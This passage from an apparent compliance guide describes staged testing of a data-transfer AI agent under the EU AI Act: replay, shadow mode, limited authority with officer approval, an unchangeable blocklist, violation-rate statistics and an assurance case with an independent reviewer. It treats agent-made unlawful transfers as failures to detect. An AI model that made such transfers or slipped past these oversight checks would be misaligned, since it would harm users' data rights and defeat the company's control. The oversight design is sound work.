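The replay needs a legal basis for using past users' data. Article 59 of the AI Act allows companies to reuse personal data in a sandbox, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, energy or transport. A job recommendation service probably doesn't qualify. The company can avoid much of the problem by replacing each file's contents with dummy data, because the agent needs only the data type, the server locations and the user's permissions. Those permissions may still be personal data if someone could link them to a user. The test network is also a good place to stage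 dilemmas by switching off servers that hold invented users' files.

In shadow mode, someone outside the team should check the facts the agent relies on against sources it doesn't use. They could ask the hosting companies where the servers are and look up what each user saw when giving consent. Checking the facts against the database the agent read them from would miss any mistakes in that database.

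Shadow mode and limited authority together take six months. The Act's articles on testing don't mention shadow mode, but it runs on live users' data, so the company should assume that it counts towards the time limit. Under limited authority, the officer approves every transfer that the agent classifies as leaving the EU. If the agent has the wrong location for a server, it might classify such a transfer as staying within the EU and send it without approval. The company should also block connections to countries it hasn't approved, using a separate list that the agent can't change.

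After a failure, the company has to find the cause and fix it before trying again. An agent that breaks the norm in 1% of opportunities has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a violation. If the company could repeat the stage up to three times without fixing the agent, the chance of at least one clean result would be 75%. The company should publish every attempt, including failed ones.

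A clean record under limited authority would still leave a lot of uncertainty. With 200 opportunities and no violations, the agent's violation rate could be as high as 1.5%, or about nine unlawful transfers a year. The company could let the agent handle transfers within the EU on its own and have the officer keep reviewing the 50 risky cases a month. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about four hours a month. In this example, the risky cases are rare, so the statistical evidence about them is weakest, but reviewing them takes little time.

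In full operation, the company should suspend the agent's transfers abroad after a confirmed violation until it has found the cause. When the software is updated or the law changes, the company should return the agent to the earliest stage affected by the change. For example, if a court strikes down an approval that the rules rely on, the lawyers need to relabel the affected cases before the agent uses that route again.

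### Joining the results into an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. One example is the safety case in the UN scheme, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as an alternative to a single performance threshold. The company starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each one.

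For the data-transfer agent, the main claim might be that it makes unlawful transfers in fewer than 2% of opportunities on the company's current network. The smaller claims could follow the four places where a deployed agent can fail:

- The rules match the law, and the checker applies them correctly. The evidence is the lawyers' test set, along with a proof that the agent never chooses a plan its checker has rejected.
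- The agent has the right facts. The evidence is the independent check in shadow mode.
- The agent carries out its plans correctly. The evidence is the inspection of transfers under limited authority.

If there were no errors in 300 test cases, 300 fact checks and 300 inspections, each kind of error would probably occur less than 1% of the time. A wrong verdict, a wrong fact or a badly executed plan can each lead to an unlawful transfer, so the three limits add up to 3%. Confidence in that total could be as low as 85%, because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. The main claim is therefore established by the 200 clean opportunities under limited authority, which tested all the parts together and gave a limit of 1.5%, and not by the separate results. Those results still help find faults and cover situations that didn't come up during those four months.

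A critic could attack the main claim itself. If its definition of a transfer left out remote access from abroad, the company could be breaking the law even if all the evidence were accurate.

The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. If the checks in shadow mode and the later audits both used the company's own list of server locations, one mistake in the list would affect both. The company could justifiably add up the opportunities from replay, shadow mode and limited authority, giving 450 in total and a limit of 0.7%, only if it had tested the same version each time and the stages were equally good at revealing violations. The stages aren't equally good at this, because replay leaves out people's reactions and shadow mode leaves out the transfers themselves.

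A third weakness is that no claim in the list covers employees who email files abroad after the agent refuses to send them. The company could add a claim that this doesn't happen and support it with searches of outgoing email, or limit the main claim to transfers made by the agent. The second option is easier, but it gives users less protection.

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead, so they may stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. An independent reviewer could be paid to write the opposing case, with access to the raw logs and the right to order new tests. For most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, the company assesses its own compliance with the Act, so it would have to invite such a reviewer itself.
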